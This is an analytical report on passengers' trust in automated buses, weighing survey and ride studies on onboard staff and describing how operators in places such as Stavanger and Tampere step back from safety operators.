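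This large difference supports keeping an employee aboard, but it doesn't show what kind. The employee in the question both watched over the bus and looked after passengers, which combines the jobs of safety operator and host. A host who cannot drive might reassure people less than the figure suggests if most of them wanted someone who could stop the bus in an emergency, but would do just as well if they mainly wanted help and company late at night. A company would need to know which of these people wanted before deciding whom to employ.

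The 13% is probably out of date, because few people in 2019 had seen an automated bus, let alone a driverless taxi in ordinary service. The relative preference for staffed vehicles may have lasted longer. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform* describes interviews in which people who had ridden an automated shuttle still preferred to have an operator aboard.

Other researchers have asked only about a bus without staff. In *People's Attitudes Toward Automated Vehicle and Transit Integration* (2021), a study of small urban areas, people who were more interested in technology or more educated were more willing to ride an automated bus with no human operator. So were people who liked driving, though we might expect them to dislike giving up the wheel. But over 60% of the respondents were unsure about the future of combining automated vehicles with public transport. Many evidently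 had no settled opinion, and small changes of wording can easily influence such answers.

### The Norwegian experiment

The most careful test of whether staff affect people's attitudes found no effect. *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles* (Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker, 2025) reports this survey experiment on 1,902 people in Norway, conducted between June and September 2022.

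Every participant read about a future service of small self-driving buses, which passengers would order through an app and might share with others. The researchers then showed illustrations with a short text, and randomly varied three details:

- whether the bus had a steward on board or drove with no staff;
- whether the seats faced forwards or towards the other passengers;
- whether the other passengers had the same ethnicity or different ones.

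Combining these gave eight versions, and each participant saw only one, chosen at random. A difference in average attitudes between the groups could therefore be attributed to the details they had seen.

Participants rated 14 statements about their attitudes from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree). Trust and usefulness were the most important themes, but the statements also covered safety, enjoyment, social norms and the climate. The average of all 14 ratings is called the "general acceptance factor". It is close to acceptance in the sense of willingness to use a service, with trust as one part of it.

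| Detail | Average score with it | Average score without it | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staff on board | 3.28 | 3.27 | 0.0% |
| Seats facing other passengers | 3.26 | 3.29 | 0.1% |
| Passengers of different ethnicities | 3.28 | 3.27 | 0.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With about 950 people in each group, the margin of error on a steward's effect is roughly 0.07 points either way. The survey could have missed a very small effect, but a steward almost certainly did not change these participants' average score by as much as a fifth of a point.

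Aasvik and colleagues also expected a steward to matter more to anxious people. They measured neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions, and found that it lowered acceptance. But anxious people did not like the service any better with a steward aboard. People who scored high on agreeableness did not react differently to the steward either.

Personality predicted acceptance better than any of the details. People who were more open to new experiences or more agreeable scored higher, while people who favoured hierarchies between social groups scored lower. These effects were small, although the paper's abstract describes the impact of personality as substantial. Someone one standard deviation above average in openness scored about 0.1 points higher on the five-point scale, and all six traits together explained only about 7% of the variation. Aasvik and colleagues also acknowledge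 that some of the trait measures were unreliable.

### Why Philadelphia and Norway disagree

The Norwegian experiment doesn't show that passengers are indifferent to staff, because some participants may not have noticed whether there was a steward, and a steward they didn't notice couldn't have changed their opinion. The analysis excluded 236 people who failed an attention check, but that check was about the direction of the seats, so participants could pass it without noticing whether a steward was present.

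The score was also very broad because it averaged 14 statements. If a steward made people feel much safer late in the evening but didn't change their views on the climate or the service's usefulness, the average would hide most of that improvement. The Philadelphia researchers asked directly about willingness to ride, which is closer to what a bus company wants to know.

Aasvik and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed somebody was supervising the bus from an operations centre. They also point out that a steward may reassure some people but remind others that the technology does not work very well, since stewards in most trials up to then had taken control when a shuttle got stuck. Earlier studies they cite found that a steward made shared vehicles less popular, at least with some groups.

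The most important difference may be that each Norwegian respondent saw only one version of the service, while the Philadelphia respondents considered both. Someone who reads only about a bus without a steward may not think about staff at all, but comparing the two buses drew the Philadelphia respondents' attention to the missing employee. Both results could therefore be right, for different situations. A new service that has never carried staff is more like the Norwegian experiment, while one that removes its safety operator after a year is more like Philadelphia, because regular passengers will notice the change. Companies that plan to begin with a safety operator should probably give more weight to the Philadelphia result, despite its age.

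Since then, nobody seems to have repeated either study with a full-sized bus and a clear choice between a safety operator, a host and no staff. Aasvik and colleagues call for stronger experiments, preferably in real-life settings.

### Age, gender and disability

Men generally view autonomous vehicles more favourably than women do. In a November 2025 poll of 8,418 adults in nine European capitals, including London, 43% of men and 32% of women supported autonomous vehicles, according to TransportXtra's *City dwellers are ambivalent about robotaxis*. Clean Cities, the campaign group behind the poll, describes its method in *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis*. The GLA also found that men were more supportive of driverless taxis and women were more concerned about road danger.

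Younger adults are usually more positive too, though the pattern is less regular. In the nine capitals, half of those aged 25 to 34 were in favour, compared with 32% of those aged 45 to 64. Opinium found that half of people over 65 saw no benefits in driverless cars, compared with 18% of those under 35. But in London, the GLA found people aged 35 to 49 more supportive than other age groups.

These differences concern the vehicle, so they don't show that women or older people would feel better with staff aboard. The Harris Poll UK found that older adults, women and people outside cities were especially concerned about losing human interaction, which is slight evidence that having staff aboard might reassure them. The Norwegian experiment can add little here, since 63% of its participants were men and only 5% were under 30.

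Disabled passengers are the group whose views on staff would be most useful to know, because they may depend on a person aboard. The GLA found disabled Londoners more concerned than others about how driverless taxis would respond to unexpected situations, but found no significant difference in their support for the vehicles or their likelihood of using them. It did not ask whether a member of staff aboard would change their minds. Everybody answered online through an emailed link, so the sample is less likely to include disabled people who find online forms difficult, and they may be among those who most need help on a bus.

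### From answers to actual journeys

Most people who answer these surveys are judging something they have never tried. Of the 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% said they would not be comfortable riding in a driverless car. Only 5% had done so, so the answers mostly reflect news stories, films and general attitudes to technology. Early riders are also unusual. The University of Texas at Austin found that people in the highest-income households were nearly four times as likely to have ridden in an automated vehicle as those in the lowest-income group. If a poll shows that people who have ridden are more positive, part of the reason may be that they already differed from other people before they rode.

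Aasvik and colleagues found a strong link between general acceptance and intention to use the service. But both measures came from the same questionnaire, so the link shows only that people's answers were consistent. The service did not exist, so the researchers could not check whether respondents would actually use it.

Stated opposition can be misleading as well. In *London's robotaxi race has a consumer adoption problem*, Chhatwal contrasts the 42% of Londoners who oppose driverless taxis with the more than 100,000 people who joined an interest list for a planned Uber and Wayve service within eight weeks. These figures do not conflict, because London has roughly seven million adults, and even if everyone on the list lived there, they would make up fewer than 2% of them. The 29% who told the GLA they were likely to use such a taxi would be about two million people. Joining a list is also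 free and a much smaller commitment than getting into the car.

For buses, the gap between what people tell surveys and what they do may be even wider, because people choose a bus mainly for its route, frequency and fare, which survey questions usually leave out. The CAVForth buses carried two members of staff, yet Stagecoach blamed low passenger numbers when it announced the end of the service.

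Surveys are more useful when researchers repeat them around a real service. In the Swiss canton of Schaffhausen, *Social Perception of Autonomous Mobility* surveyed residents in three waves, starting before a self-driving shuttle began running and continuing while it ran. The surveys covered the shuttle's town and two others nearby, which makes it easier to separate the shuttle's effect from a general change in opinion. A company about to remove its safety operator could use the same design, with one wave before the change and another a few months after. It should also count how many people board on the same route in both periods, at the same fare and timetable, including after dark.

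## What passengers report after riding, and what earns their trust

Passengers who have ridden an automated bus usually say they felt safe. In nearly every study, however, a member of staff rode with them, so high safety ratings may reflect trust in that person as much as in the bus. A company that plans to remove its safety operator therefore needs to know how much passengers trust the bus itself.

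### Rides with staff aboard

The best evidence on a full-sized bus comes from CAVForth, a Scottish service with a safety driver and a host on board. *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers' Views* (Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 490 passengers, taken straight after their trips between May and July 2023. About 95% felt that the bus had driven safely, and 62% said the technology was better than they had expected, but only 38% would have felt comfortable on the same trip with no staff on board.

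The 95% and 38% figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure what the staff added. The first question was about the driving. The second was about comfort without staff, which also depends on who would help after a breakdown or deal with a drunk passenger. But these passengers had just watched the bus handle traffic lights and motorway lane changes, and most still wanted somebody there, so one good ride is evidently not enough to make people comfortable without staff.

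Small shuttles had received similar ratings a few years earlier. *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* (Bellone, Ismailogullari and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 837 riders of free shuttles in Gdansk, Helsinki, Tallinn and Kongsberg between late 2017 and late 2019. On a scale of 1 to 7, average ratings of road safety ranged from 5.6 in Kongsberg to 6.6 in Gdansk. Most riders also said they would use the shuttle without an operator in future, which is more encouraging than the Scottish result. However, these shuttles averaged only 7 to 8 km/h, and the safety operators ran the survey themselves, which may have made some passengers reluctant to criticise the service.

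The route seems to have mattered more than the make of shuttle. Gdansk and Tallinn used different makes on quiet roads, and both scored higher for overall experience than Helsinki and Kongsberg, where the shuttles mixed more with other traffic. The Kongsberg shuttle ran partly on pedestrian paths, and its route took 37 minutes. Only 54 people responded in Kongsberg, so its exact scores are unreliable, but a company should still be wary of assuming that good ratings on a quiet loop will carry over to a busy street.

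Bellone and colleagues also summarise a survey of 957 shuttle passengers in Neuhausen, Switzerland, from the winter of 2018–19. The passengers rated comfort and safety very positively but complained of sudden braking. The shuttle ran between the town centre and Industrieplatz, according to the regional promotion agency Greater Zurich Area. The repeated opinion surveys described earlier covered residents of the same area, whereas this one covered people who had ridden the shuttle. Bellone and colleagues don't mention how the shuttle was staffed, so the result can't separate trust in the machine from trust in a person.

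### Feeling safe from other passengers

An early Finnish study found that passengers can trust the driving and still feel uneasy aboard. In *Passenger's subjective traffic safety, in-vehicle security and emergency management*, Salonen (2018) analysed interviews with 197 of the 19,021 passengers who rode automated shuttles in Vantaa in summer 2015. The interviewees rated traffic safety better than on an ordinary bus, but 64% rated their personal security worse or much worse. Women felt less secure than men.

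This result is old, but the good rating for traffic safety makes sense. HSL's *Driverless buses take visitors to the Kivistö housing fair from 10 July* (2015) says the shuttles ran on a fenced path for pedestrians and cyclists, away from cars. The poor rating for personal security is harder to explain, because the service took visitors to a housing fair and ran only between 10 am and 6 pm. ERTICO's *Vantaa to trial automated buses* (2015) mentions a control room, and 2getthere, which makes a competing shuttle, says there were also safety stewards in Vantaa. If so, many passengers were probably imagining a future bus without stewards when they answered.

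2getthere offers two other explanations. The Vantaa shuttles held up to ten people, while its own ParkShuttle in the Netherlands carries up to 24, which gives more protection against bad behaviour. ParkShuttle's passengers had also commuted on it for years, whereas people in Vantaa were judging a temporary demonstration. Both explanations serve the company's interests, but they are plausible.

The later shuttle riders in the four cities rated personal security between 5.8 and 6.6 out of 7, slightly higher than road safety. These scores need not contradict the Vantaa result, because Salonen asked for a comparison with an ordinary bus, and someone could give a shuttle six out of seven and still feel safer with a driver. The operator aboard probably raised the scores in the four cities too.

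Some studies find a difference between men and women, but not all do. In Scotland, women were as likely as men to say that the bus drove safely, but significantly less likely to feel comfortable with no staff aboard. Fonzone and colleagues suggest that the women were worried about antisocial behaviour rather than the technology. They also cite a Spanish study of 1,062 people in which women were more satisfied than men with an automated shuttle but more reluctant to ride it alone. A later Finnish study found no significant difference between the sexes, according to Intelligent Transport's *Study reveals trust and safety among top priorities for self-driving cars*. The Finnish study surveyed only 141 people, some of whom had ridden in a car rather than a bus, so it is weak evidence that women's concerns have gone away.

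Salonen pointed out in UIC's *Finland is at the forefront of research in autonomous buses* that people have got used to lifts without staff. But a lift ride usually lasts less than a minute, and a passenger can get out at the next floor. A passenger on a late-night bus may be left with a threatening stranger for much longer, so familiarity with the technology may not be enough to earn passengers' trust.

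### Rides with the staff hidden or absent

Some researchers have tried to remove the influence of staff by disguising them. For *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020) took 119 people around an office campus in Berlin, on rides that lasted 37 minutes on average. A safety steward had to be aboard, so the researchers introduced the steward as a minute-taker. An interviewer was also aboard.

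The riders surveyed were not very worried about safety. On a scale from 1 (not at all worried) to 6 (extremely worried), they averaged 1.7 for their own safety and 2.6 for that of people outside the shuttle. The US Department of Transportation's *Almost 90 percent of automated shuttle bus riders surveyed* (2019) reports that almost nine in ten were not worried or only slightly worried about their own safety.

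On 28 of the 62 rides, somebody pressed the emergency button, usually to see what the shuttle would do. Nordhoff and colleagues had told participants that they could press it, so curiosity is enough to explain the result, although the researchers think it suggests that participants believed the shuttle had no driver.

The disguise also had limits. If a car or bicycle blocked the way, the steward had to move it or drive around it, which a minute-taker would not normally do. Harassment was also very unlikely with two members of the research team in a six-seat shuttle. Most importantly, no comparison group rode with a visible steward. The study therefore shows that people can feel safe without an obvious driver, but not how much safer they would have felt with a visible one.

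In September 2019, Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers during Driverless Shuttle*, went further and removed the steward altogether. Sixteen people rode a shuttle on a closed track near Salzburg, first alone and then in three staged situations:

- An actor played loud music, sat too close and waved his arms about.
- More people wanted to board than the shuttle could hold.
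- The shuttle stopped abruptly between stops and stayed there for about six minutes.

After every ride, all the participants said they had felt "safe" or "very safe". But the track was only 150 metres long, with no other traffic, and each ride normally took about 90 seconds. Participants also knew that a control room was supervising them, and some said they trusted the control room. Passengers may therefore be relying on a person even when no staff are aboard.

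Dargahi Nobari, Motal and colleagues (2026), in *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform for Research*, describe the reverse arrangement in Dortmund, where a human drives a shuttle that appears to drive itself. A wall hides the driver from the nine passenger seats, and three monitors on the wall show the road ahead. For ethical reasons, the researchers tell passengers that a driver is aboard, but passengers can't speak to the driver during the trip.

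The paper is mainly about the vehicle and its equipment. Researchers can use the vehicle to study how passengers behave when they have nobody to ask for help, or how they react to speeds higher than today's shuttles reach. They can't use it to measure trust in an automated driving system, because a person drives and the passengers know it.

Dargahi Nobari and colleagues also cite a study in which passengers on a staffed shuttle wore headsets that recorded their brain activity. The recordings showed no raised stress. But these passengers, mentioned earlier, still preferred to have an operator aboard, so their calm may have depended partly on the operator's presence.

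### Other reasons for high marks

The table shows how much the ride studies differ.

| Study | Riders | Route | Speed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salonen, Vantaa, 2015 | 197 | About 1 km, fenced off from cars | Slow | Stewards, according to 2getthere |
| Bellone and colleagues, four cities, 2017–19 | 837 | About 2 km, or 5 km in Kongsberg | 7–8 km/h on average | Safety operator |
| Neuhausen, 2018–19 | 957 | Town centre to Industrieplatz | Not given | Not given |
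| Nordhoff and colleagues, Berlin | 119 | 1.5 km on an office campus | 10 km/h on average | Disguised steward and an interviewer |
| Luger-Bazinger and colleagues, Salzburg, 2019 | 16 | 150 m closed track | About 6 km/h on average | None aboard; a control room |
| Fonzone and colleagues, Scotland, 2023 | 490 | 22 km of public road | Up to 80 km/h | Safety driver and host |

Self-selection affects all of these surveys, because people who would refuse to board an automated bus don't fill in a questionnaire on one. In Scotland, 83% of respondents were riding to try out the technology, 6% were commuting, and two-thirds were men. About 80% of the passengers the researchers approached took part, so the results probably represent riders well, but not people who didn't ride. The Berlin researchers recruited partly through a meetup group for people who wanted to ride in an automated vehicle.

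Novelty may also affect the responses, because 85% of the Scottish respondents were riding the service for the first time, and a first ride can be enjoyable simply because it is new. Fonzone and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which passengers first judged a shuttle by its safety and travel time, but cared most about comfort once they had ridden it more often. A survey of first-time riders may therefore miss what would annoy a commuter after three months.

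Low speed also makes it easier to feel safe. "Yes, it's slow, so it's safe", one Berlin participant said, and another would not have trusted the shuttle above 80 km/h. But low speed can't be the whole explanation, because the Scottish buses came close to 80 km/h and still got excellent marks, though they had a professional driver at the wheel.

### An experiment that would separate the person from the machine

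Researchers could isolate the effect of onboard staff by running the same bus on the same route and drawing lots each day to decide which staff, if any, are aboard. The Norwegian survey experiment assigned a steward at random, but its participants only looked at illustrations. Nobody seems to have done this with real passengers on a public road. Before-and-after surveys are more common, and Interreg Central Europe (2026) includes one that covers changes of opinion and the sense of safety during a shuttle ride. Such surveys can show that a ride changed people's minds, but not what the staff contributed if every ride had the same staffing.

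The experiment would need three arrangements: a safety operator at the wheel, a host who cannot drive, and no staff aboard, with a link to a control room. Only a service approved to run without a safety operator could safely try all three. Other services could place the safety operator behind a wall, as in Dortmund, and vary only whether a host is present. This would measure the effect of visible staff, but not trust in the machine alone, because the researchers would have to tell passengers about the hidden operator.

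Passengers should find out who is aboard when the bus arrives, and be free to wait for the next one. The researchers should count those who wait, since ordinary ride surveys miss them. They should ask separately about crashes, other passengers and emergencies, and include trips after dark. Checking a month later who had ridden again would also help, since Fonzone and colleagues cite another Swedish study in which people's stated intentions did not reliably predict whether they used a shuttle.

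If 95% of passengers feel safe with an operator and 90% without, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because people on the same bus experience the same braking and tend to give similar answers. With ten respondents per trip and a correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the number rises to about 625 per group, or roughly 1,900 in all. The Scottish researchers collected 490 responses in two months, so a similar service would need about eight months.

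### What a company can do

Companies have to decide how to treat passengers without waiting for that experiment. Some evidence supports several measures, but none of the ride studies randomly assigned any of them to passengers of a public service.

| Measure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Smooth braking | Survey before and after rides, with a count of abrupt brakes |
| Explaining unexpected stops | Interviews and small user tests |
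| A host who answers questions | Passenger ratings without a comparison group; one survey experiment found no effect |
| An emergency call that somebody answers | A small staged test without a comparison group |
| Accessible boarding | Practice and operators' observations |
| Gradual withdrawal of staff | Surveys before and after a trial |
| Prompt disclosure after an incident | Practice alone |

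Smooth braking has the best evidence. Long, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, surveyed 161 people before and after they rode a shuttle in Dunedin, Florida. The shuttle ran around a 1.6-kilometre loop at up to 20 km/h with an attendant aboard, and a researcher counted how often it braked abruptly. In the statistical model, each additional abrupt brake made the odds of a rider's attitude getting worse, rather than staying the same, about seven times higher, with a wide plausible range of about 4 to 15.

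Heavy traffic might have caused both the braking and the discomfort, since rough rides weren't randomly assigned. But the effect is large and fits what passengers say elsewhere. In Scotland, a quarter of respondents found the braking too abrupt, and those who thought the ride was smooth were about 30 percentage points more likely to say the technology had exceeded their expectations.

A company can prevent some abrupt stops without weakening the brakes. The Dunedin shuttle stopped for grass and branches growing into the road, and also when it lost its communications link. Zhong and colleagues attribute abrupt stops on the American shuttle for older and disabled people to steam from manholes and lost satellite corrections. Cutting back plants is cheap, and a test run can reveal where the signal drops out. But a company should not make the bus slower to react to a real pedestrian just to please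 passengers.

Passengers ask for **explanations of unexpected stops**. When the Berlin shuttle stopped for no visible reason, one participant wondered whether there was a child in the street. Others wanted a screen that showed what the shuttle had detected. In *Safety and security perception in shared autonomous shuttles*, an evaluation with 66 people online and 12 on a shuttle, participants preferred brief messages that combined sound and images, which they found most effective for announcing manoeuvres, faults and emergencies.

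In the Salzburg study, if nobody had called the control room within 60 seconds of the staged stop, passengers heard an announcement that there was a technical problem and the ride would continue. Everyone still felt safe afterwards, but the study had no comparison group that heard nothing during the stop, so the announcement may have made no difference.

A message explaining why the bus stopped should include only what the system has established. If a bus mistakes steam for an obstacle, "the bus has stopped because it detected something ahead" is true, while "the bus has stopped for a pedestrian" may not be. Too many messages also irritate passengers, and one in Berlin complained that the shuttle's warning bell had rung about ten times. Explanations can't make up for bad driving either. Passengers who hear the same explanation every time the bus stops near a hedge will reasonably conclude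 that it handles hedges poorly.

**A host who answers questions** is popular with passengers. The Scottish respondents rated staff helpfulness 4.88 out of 5, higher than punctuality, journey time or any feature of the bus. Passengers satisfied with the service were also much more likely to recommend it, whereas satisfaction with the driving style had no clear average effect on whether they did. But the service score included overall satisfaction with the trip, and people who were satisfied with the trip would naturally be more likely to recommend the service. Every bus had a host, so we can't tell from the ratings how passengers would have felt without one.

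The case for a host is therefore mostly practical. Many Scottish passengers had not expected the driver to steer manually on parts of the route, and a host could have told them before the bus set off. This matters because people with high expectations were less likely to say the ride had exceeded their expectations. However, the researchers asked about expectations only after the trip, when people may not have remembered them accurately.

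Participants in Salzburg most often asked for an emergency call that somebody answers. Nearly half of their 45 suggestions for feeling safer concerned contact with the control room. All 16 wanted to be able to reach it after an unexpected stop, 11 wanted this in an emergency or if another passenger harassed them, and only five wanted it for information about the route. Some also asked for a faster connection and clearer sound, which installing a button does not guarantee.

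A company can check its system by making unannounced calls at different times, including late at night, and recording how long a person takes to answer. It should also keep the call button well away from the emergency stop, because an abrupt stop could throw somebody to the floor. The Berlin participants had permission to experiment, but their curiosity suggests that some passengers will press any button they find.

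The Salzburg test provides little evidence about real harassment, because only three participants were women and at least one participant realised that the unpleasant passenger was an actor. Until a company can say who would come to help and how quickly, a host on late buses is better protection than a call button.

Accessible boarding gets less attention in ride surveys, even though 16% of the Scottish respondents had a disability or health problem that could limit their travel choices. On the American shuttle, the ramp had to be long to keep the slope gentle, and staff could not use it at some stops. The hooks that secured wheelchairs worked well during the ride, but passengers had trouble fastening them without help, especially the hooks behind the chair.

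These are operators' observations, and nobody tested whether better equipment increased trust. But a company doesn't need an experiment to justify providing a working ramp. Before the service opens, it should have wheelchair users try every stop, including getting off without the operator's help. If they can't, the bus isn't ready to carry them without staff, even if it drives well.

**Gradual withdrawal of staff** rests on the idea that people who have ridden with an operator will be more willing to ride without one. Fonzone and colleagues cite a Spanish trial of a full-sized tourist bus that supports this, but its researchers surveyed 300 people before the trial and only 105 after it, and the bus travelled at 11 km/h. The Scottish result suggests that operators should not be withdrawn too quickly, since most passengers were still not comfortable without staff straight after a good ride.

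Once a bus has approval to run without a safety operator, the company could sensibly replace the operator with a host, then remove the host from quiet daytime trips first. Passengers would then get used to the empty driving seat while the host is still there to answer questions. Late trips should probably keep a host the longest, because fear of other passengers may not fade as people get used to the driving. Nobody seems to have compared a gradual change with a sudden one, so the company should track how many people stop riding at each step.

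**Prompt disclosure after an incident** has the weakest evidence behind it, although incidents clearly damage passengers' attitudes. During the Dunedin survey, the shuttle braked abruptly and another vehicle hit it from behind. Nobody was hurt, but all four participants aboard became more negative about riding the shuttle and about driving near it. The University of Eastern Finland's *Pioneering study explores passengers' experiences of self-driving cars in winter conditions* reports that passengers were unwilling to accept technological errors. Neither study tested whether an honest explanation would win people back.

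Companies should give an early account of a collision, because passengers have to decide whether to board the next morning. Within a day, a company can usually say what happened, whether anyone was hurt, who or what was driving, and whether the service will continue. It can publish the cause and any changes later. After the Gothenburg collision, the detailed account took six months to become public. Companies should also avoid simply blaming the other driver. If a tram or car hits a bus that stopped without an obvious reason, passengers will want to know whether the bus will stop like that again.

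### Trust the bus has not earned

Several of these measures put a reassuring employee in front of passengers, who may persuade them to trust a driving system that doesn't deserve it. Nordhoff and colleagues hid their steward because visible staff may have inflated the safety ratings in earlier studies.

Passengers can't easily correct this mistake from experience. If a bus had a serious crash every 100,000 kilometres, which is far too often for a city service, a passenger on the 22-kilometre Scottish route would still complete the trip without one 99.98% of the time. People can judge from one ride whether the braking is comfortable, but not whether the bus is safe enough to run without a driver.

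Ratings from staffed rides are most misleading when a company uses them as evidence for removing the staff. If 95% of passengers felt safe with a driver at the wheel, that shows they like the present service, but it is very little evidence of how safe they would feel without the driver and no evidence of how safe they would be.

Companies need not hide their staff or make them less friendly, because some of the extra trust is justified. An attentive safety operator does make the bus safer, and passengers can reasonably expect a host to help with a wheelchair or a frightening passenger. Trust is misplaced when passengers misunderstand what the person can do, for example by assuming that a host in uniform could take the wheel. To trust the service the right amount, passengers need honest information about that person's job.

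The information can be short. A sign by the door might read, "The driver is watching the road and can take control at any time." On a bus with a host, it might read, "Our host can help you and call the control room, but cannot drive this bus." The second sign may make some passengers more nervous. If they had thought the host was a driver, that is the intended effect, because their trust was too high.

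Some passengers will ignore the sign, and many don't want to assess the technology themselves. One Berlin participant reasoned that transport companies are responsible for safety, so "once they open the service, it's safe". Most people treat trains and lifts this way, which is reasonable as long as the company and the regulator have done their work. But it means a company can't treat passengers' confidence as independent evidence for its safety case.

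A company can check whether passengers understood its information by asking them, as they get off, what the host could have done in an emergency. If many of them think the host could have driven the bus, the company should correct that misunderstanding before it reports their satisfaction.

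## Deciding when the safety operator can leave the bus

Before a company removes the safety operator, it has to list everything the operator does and show that the driving system, a host or the control room can do each task. The list should include rare tasks, such as getting people out of a bus full of smoke. Companies usually withdraw staff in steps, and before each step they should decide what evidence they need and what would make them reverse that step.

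### The usual steps

| Who looks after the bus | Evidence needed before this step | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety operator and host | Closed-course tests, trips on the route without passengers, operators who have practised with faults | A late or failed takeover, or driving that engineers can't explain |
| Safety operator alone | Few urgent takeovers, and passengers who seldom need help between stops | Operators who report distraction, or passengers who fall |
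| Host aboard, with remote supervision | Proof that the bus would have coped where operators took over, a safe way to stop on every section, a rehearsed control room and official approval | A collision the bus helped to cause, a stop in a dangerous place, or repeated loss of contact |
| Nobody aboard | A log of everything the host had to do, and tests in which passengers board, call for help and get out without staff | An unanswered emergency call, a stranded passenger, or help that arrives too late |

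Companies don't have to take every step. Running a bus with only a safety operator saves a wage, but the operator then has two jobs, and people who have other tasks are worse at noticing automation failures. On a busy route, it may be safer to keep both the operator and the host until the operator can leave. By then the host will also have had months to learn what passengers need.

Rehearsing the operator's departure would make it less abrupt. For several weeks, the operator would stay in the driving seat but act only to prevent harm, while the control room handled every request from the bus. Each time the operator had to act, the company would learn of a task that nobody else was ready to do.

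A host who persuades a van driver to move or frees a jammed door may make the bus look more independent than it is. The company should log this help before it considers running the bus with no staff aboard.

The company also has to be able to put safety operators back on the bus. If it has redeployed them, or bought buses without manual controls, its only option when something goes wrong is to suspend the service. It should keep enough trained operators to staff the route at short notice, and have them drive regularly.

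### Stavanger's four years of testing

Kolumbus, the public transport authority for the Stavanger region, began with small shuttles in the Forus business district in 2017. Norwegian law did not yet allow driverless vehicles on local roads. For a commuter service planned for June 2018, Kolumbus therefore put an employee aboard who could brake in an emergency, according to newsinenglish.no's *First self-driving bus ready to roll* (2018).

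The full-size bus, a Karsan e-ATAK, is 8.3 metres long and holds up to 52 passengers. Kolumbus says it started running between the city centre and the concert house on 10 May 2022, but Urban Transport Magazine dates its first passenger service to June. IAA Transportation's *Unsupervised Autonomous Scheduled Bus* (2026) describes the first route as 2.6 kilometres long, with roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. In 2023, Kolumbus and the bus company Vy added a tunnel about 800 metres long and junctions with traffic lights to the route.

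Satellite positioning doesn't work in a tunnel, so the bus finds its way with lidar and odometry, which uses the turning of the wheels to estimate how far the bus has moved. At its top speed of 40 km/h, the bus spends at least 72 seconds in the tunnel. A breakdown there would be more serious than one on a street, because passengers can't step out onto a pavement. A safety operator could try to drive the bus out. If there is no operator on board, the company has to plan who would move the bus and who would lead the passengers to safety.

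Computer Weekly's *Norway's autonomous bus moves into the fast lane*, written before the approval, reports that the bus went from about 85% autonomous in 2022 to 99%. The safety driver still stepped in for things like an unexpected obstacle or a badly parked vehicle. Espen Strand Henriksen of Kolumbus cited the 99% figure as a reason to believe the bus could run without human intervention.

That figure is hard to interpret. If it means distance, the driver steered for an average of 26 metres on each 2.6-kilometre trip, roughly what it takes to get round a parked van. A bus that needs this help on every trip needs a driver on board. But the driver might have driven one whole trip in every hundred, perhaps because of a diversion, and a company could cancel that trip. Karsan reported a similar figure, 98%, for about 3,000 kilometres of automated driving in Paris. If that also means distance,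 a person drove about 60 kilometres, but the percentage doesn't show why.

In Stavanger, the control room does part of the safety operator's work. The bus needs the control room's permission to change lanes or overtake, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026). This is remote assistance, since the bus still steers itself. If nobody answers, a bus stuck behind a parked van presumably waits, which delays passengers but is safer than overtaking without permission.

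### What Norway approved, and what has happened since

The Norwegian Public Roads Administration gave its approval in April 2026 for selected sections of the route. Passengers on the "driverless" bus will still ride with an employee. *Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss* (Staunstrup, 2026) describes a host who helps passengers but doesn't drive. Teknisk Ukeblad calls this person a representative of the authorities who will also deal with unforeseen problems. Stavanger has therefore received approval for the third step in the table.

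It is less clear whether passengers have ridden without a safety operator yet. The published dates disagree:

- Drones' *Autonomous public transportation* has the driverless bus carrying passengers since April 2026.
- Wilkins, in *Norway Approves Autonomous Buses for Public Roads*, cites the Norwegian broadcaster NRK for a start in May, on a loop past a hospital and a university, provided the bus first passed a conditional pilot.
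- Karsan aimed to start by the third quarter of 2026, according to Sustainable Bus.
- On 22 July, Teknisk Ukeblad still expected the start "later this month", on a much longer route than the existing 2.6 kilometres.

Kolumbus, Vy and the roads authority do not seem to have announced a first passenger trip without a safety operator. The April date probably comes from confusing the approval with the start of service, since reports from May and July still describe the start as upcoming. The approval is well documented, but Stavanger is not evidence of how such a service performs until one of these three bodies confirms that it is running and publishes results.

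The longer route needs its own safety case. Four years of experience in the city centre shows how the bus handles the tunnel and roundabouts there, but not how it would handle a junction it has never crossed. Statens vegvesen's *Veiledning til søker*, the roads authority's guide for applicants, calls for an application even for a test on a closed or private site.

The authority also had to consider the Gothenburg collision, which involved the same model of bus. According to Staunstrup, it decided that the accident did not change the risks in Stavanger. Stavanger has no trams, which gives some support to this decision. But the Swedish agency had criticised both the bus's driving and the safety driver's ability to intervene. Removing the driver makes the second criticism irrelevant and the first more important, since a car or another bus can also run into a vehicle that brakes without warning.

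Good sensors only partly address this concern. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that the lidar and thermal cameras have worked particularly well in Stavanger's fog and rain, when a human driver sees poorly. In Gothenburg, though, the bus apparently detected the oncoming vehicle, and the problem was how hard it then braked.

### Tampere's easier route

Line 301 in Tampere began running without safety operators on 24 June 2026, according to Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026). The city had run the line with safety operators since November 2025, whereas Stavanger tested its full-size bus for almost four years before getting approval.

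Conditions in Tampere help justify the difference. Line 301 is shorter than the Stavanger route, and its buses carry at most 12 passengers, all belted, at no more than 25 km/h. Stopping is therefore a simpler response to a problem than it would be on a faster, fuller bus in Stavanger. The seven months also included a winter, which a trial of the same length starting in spring would have missed.

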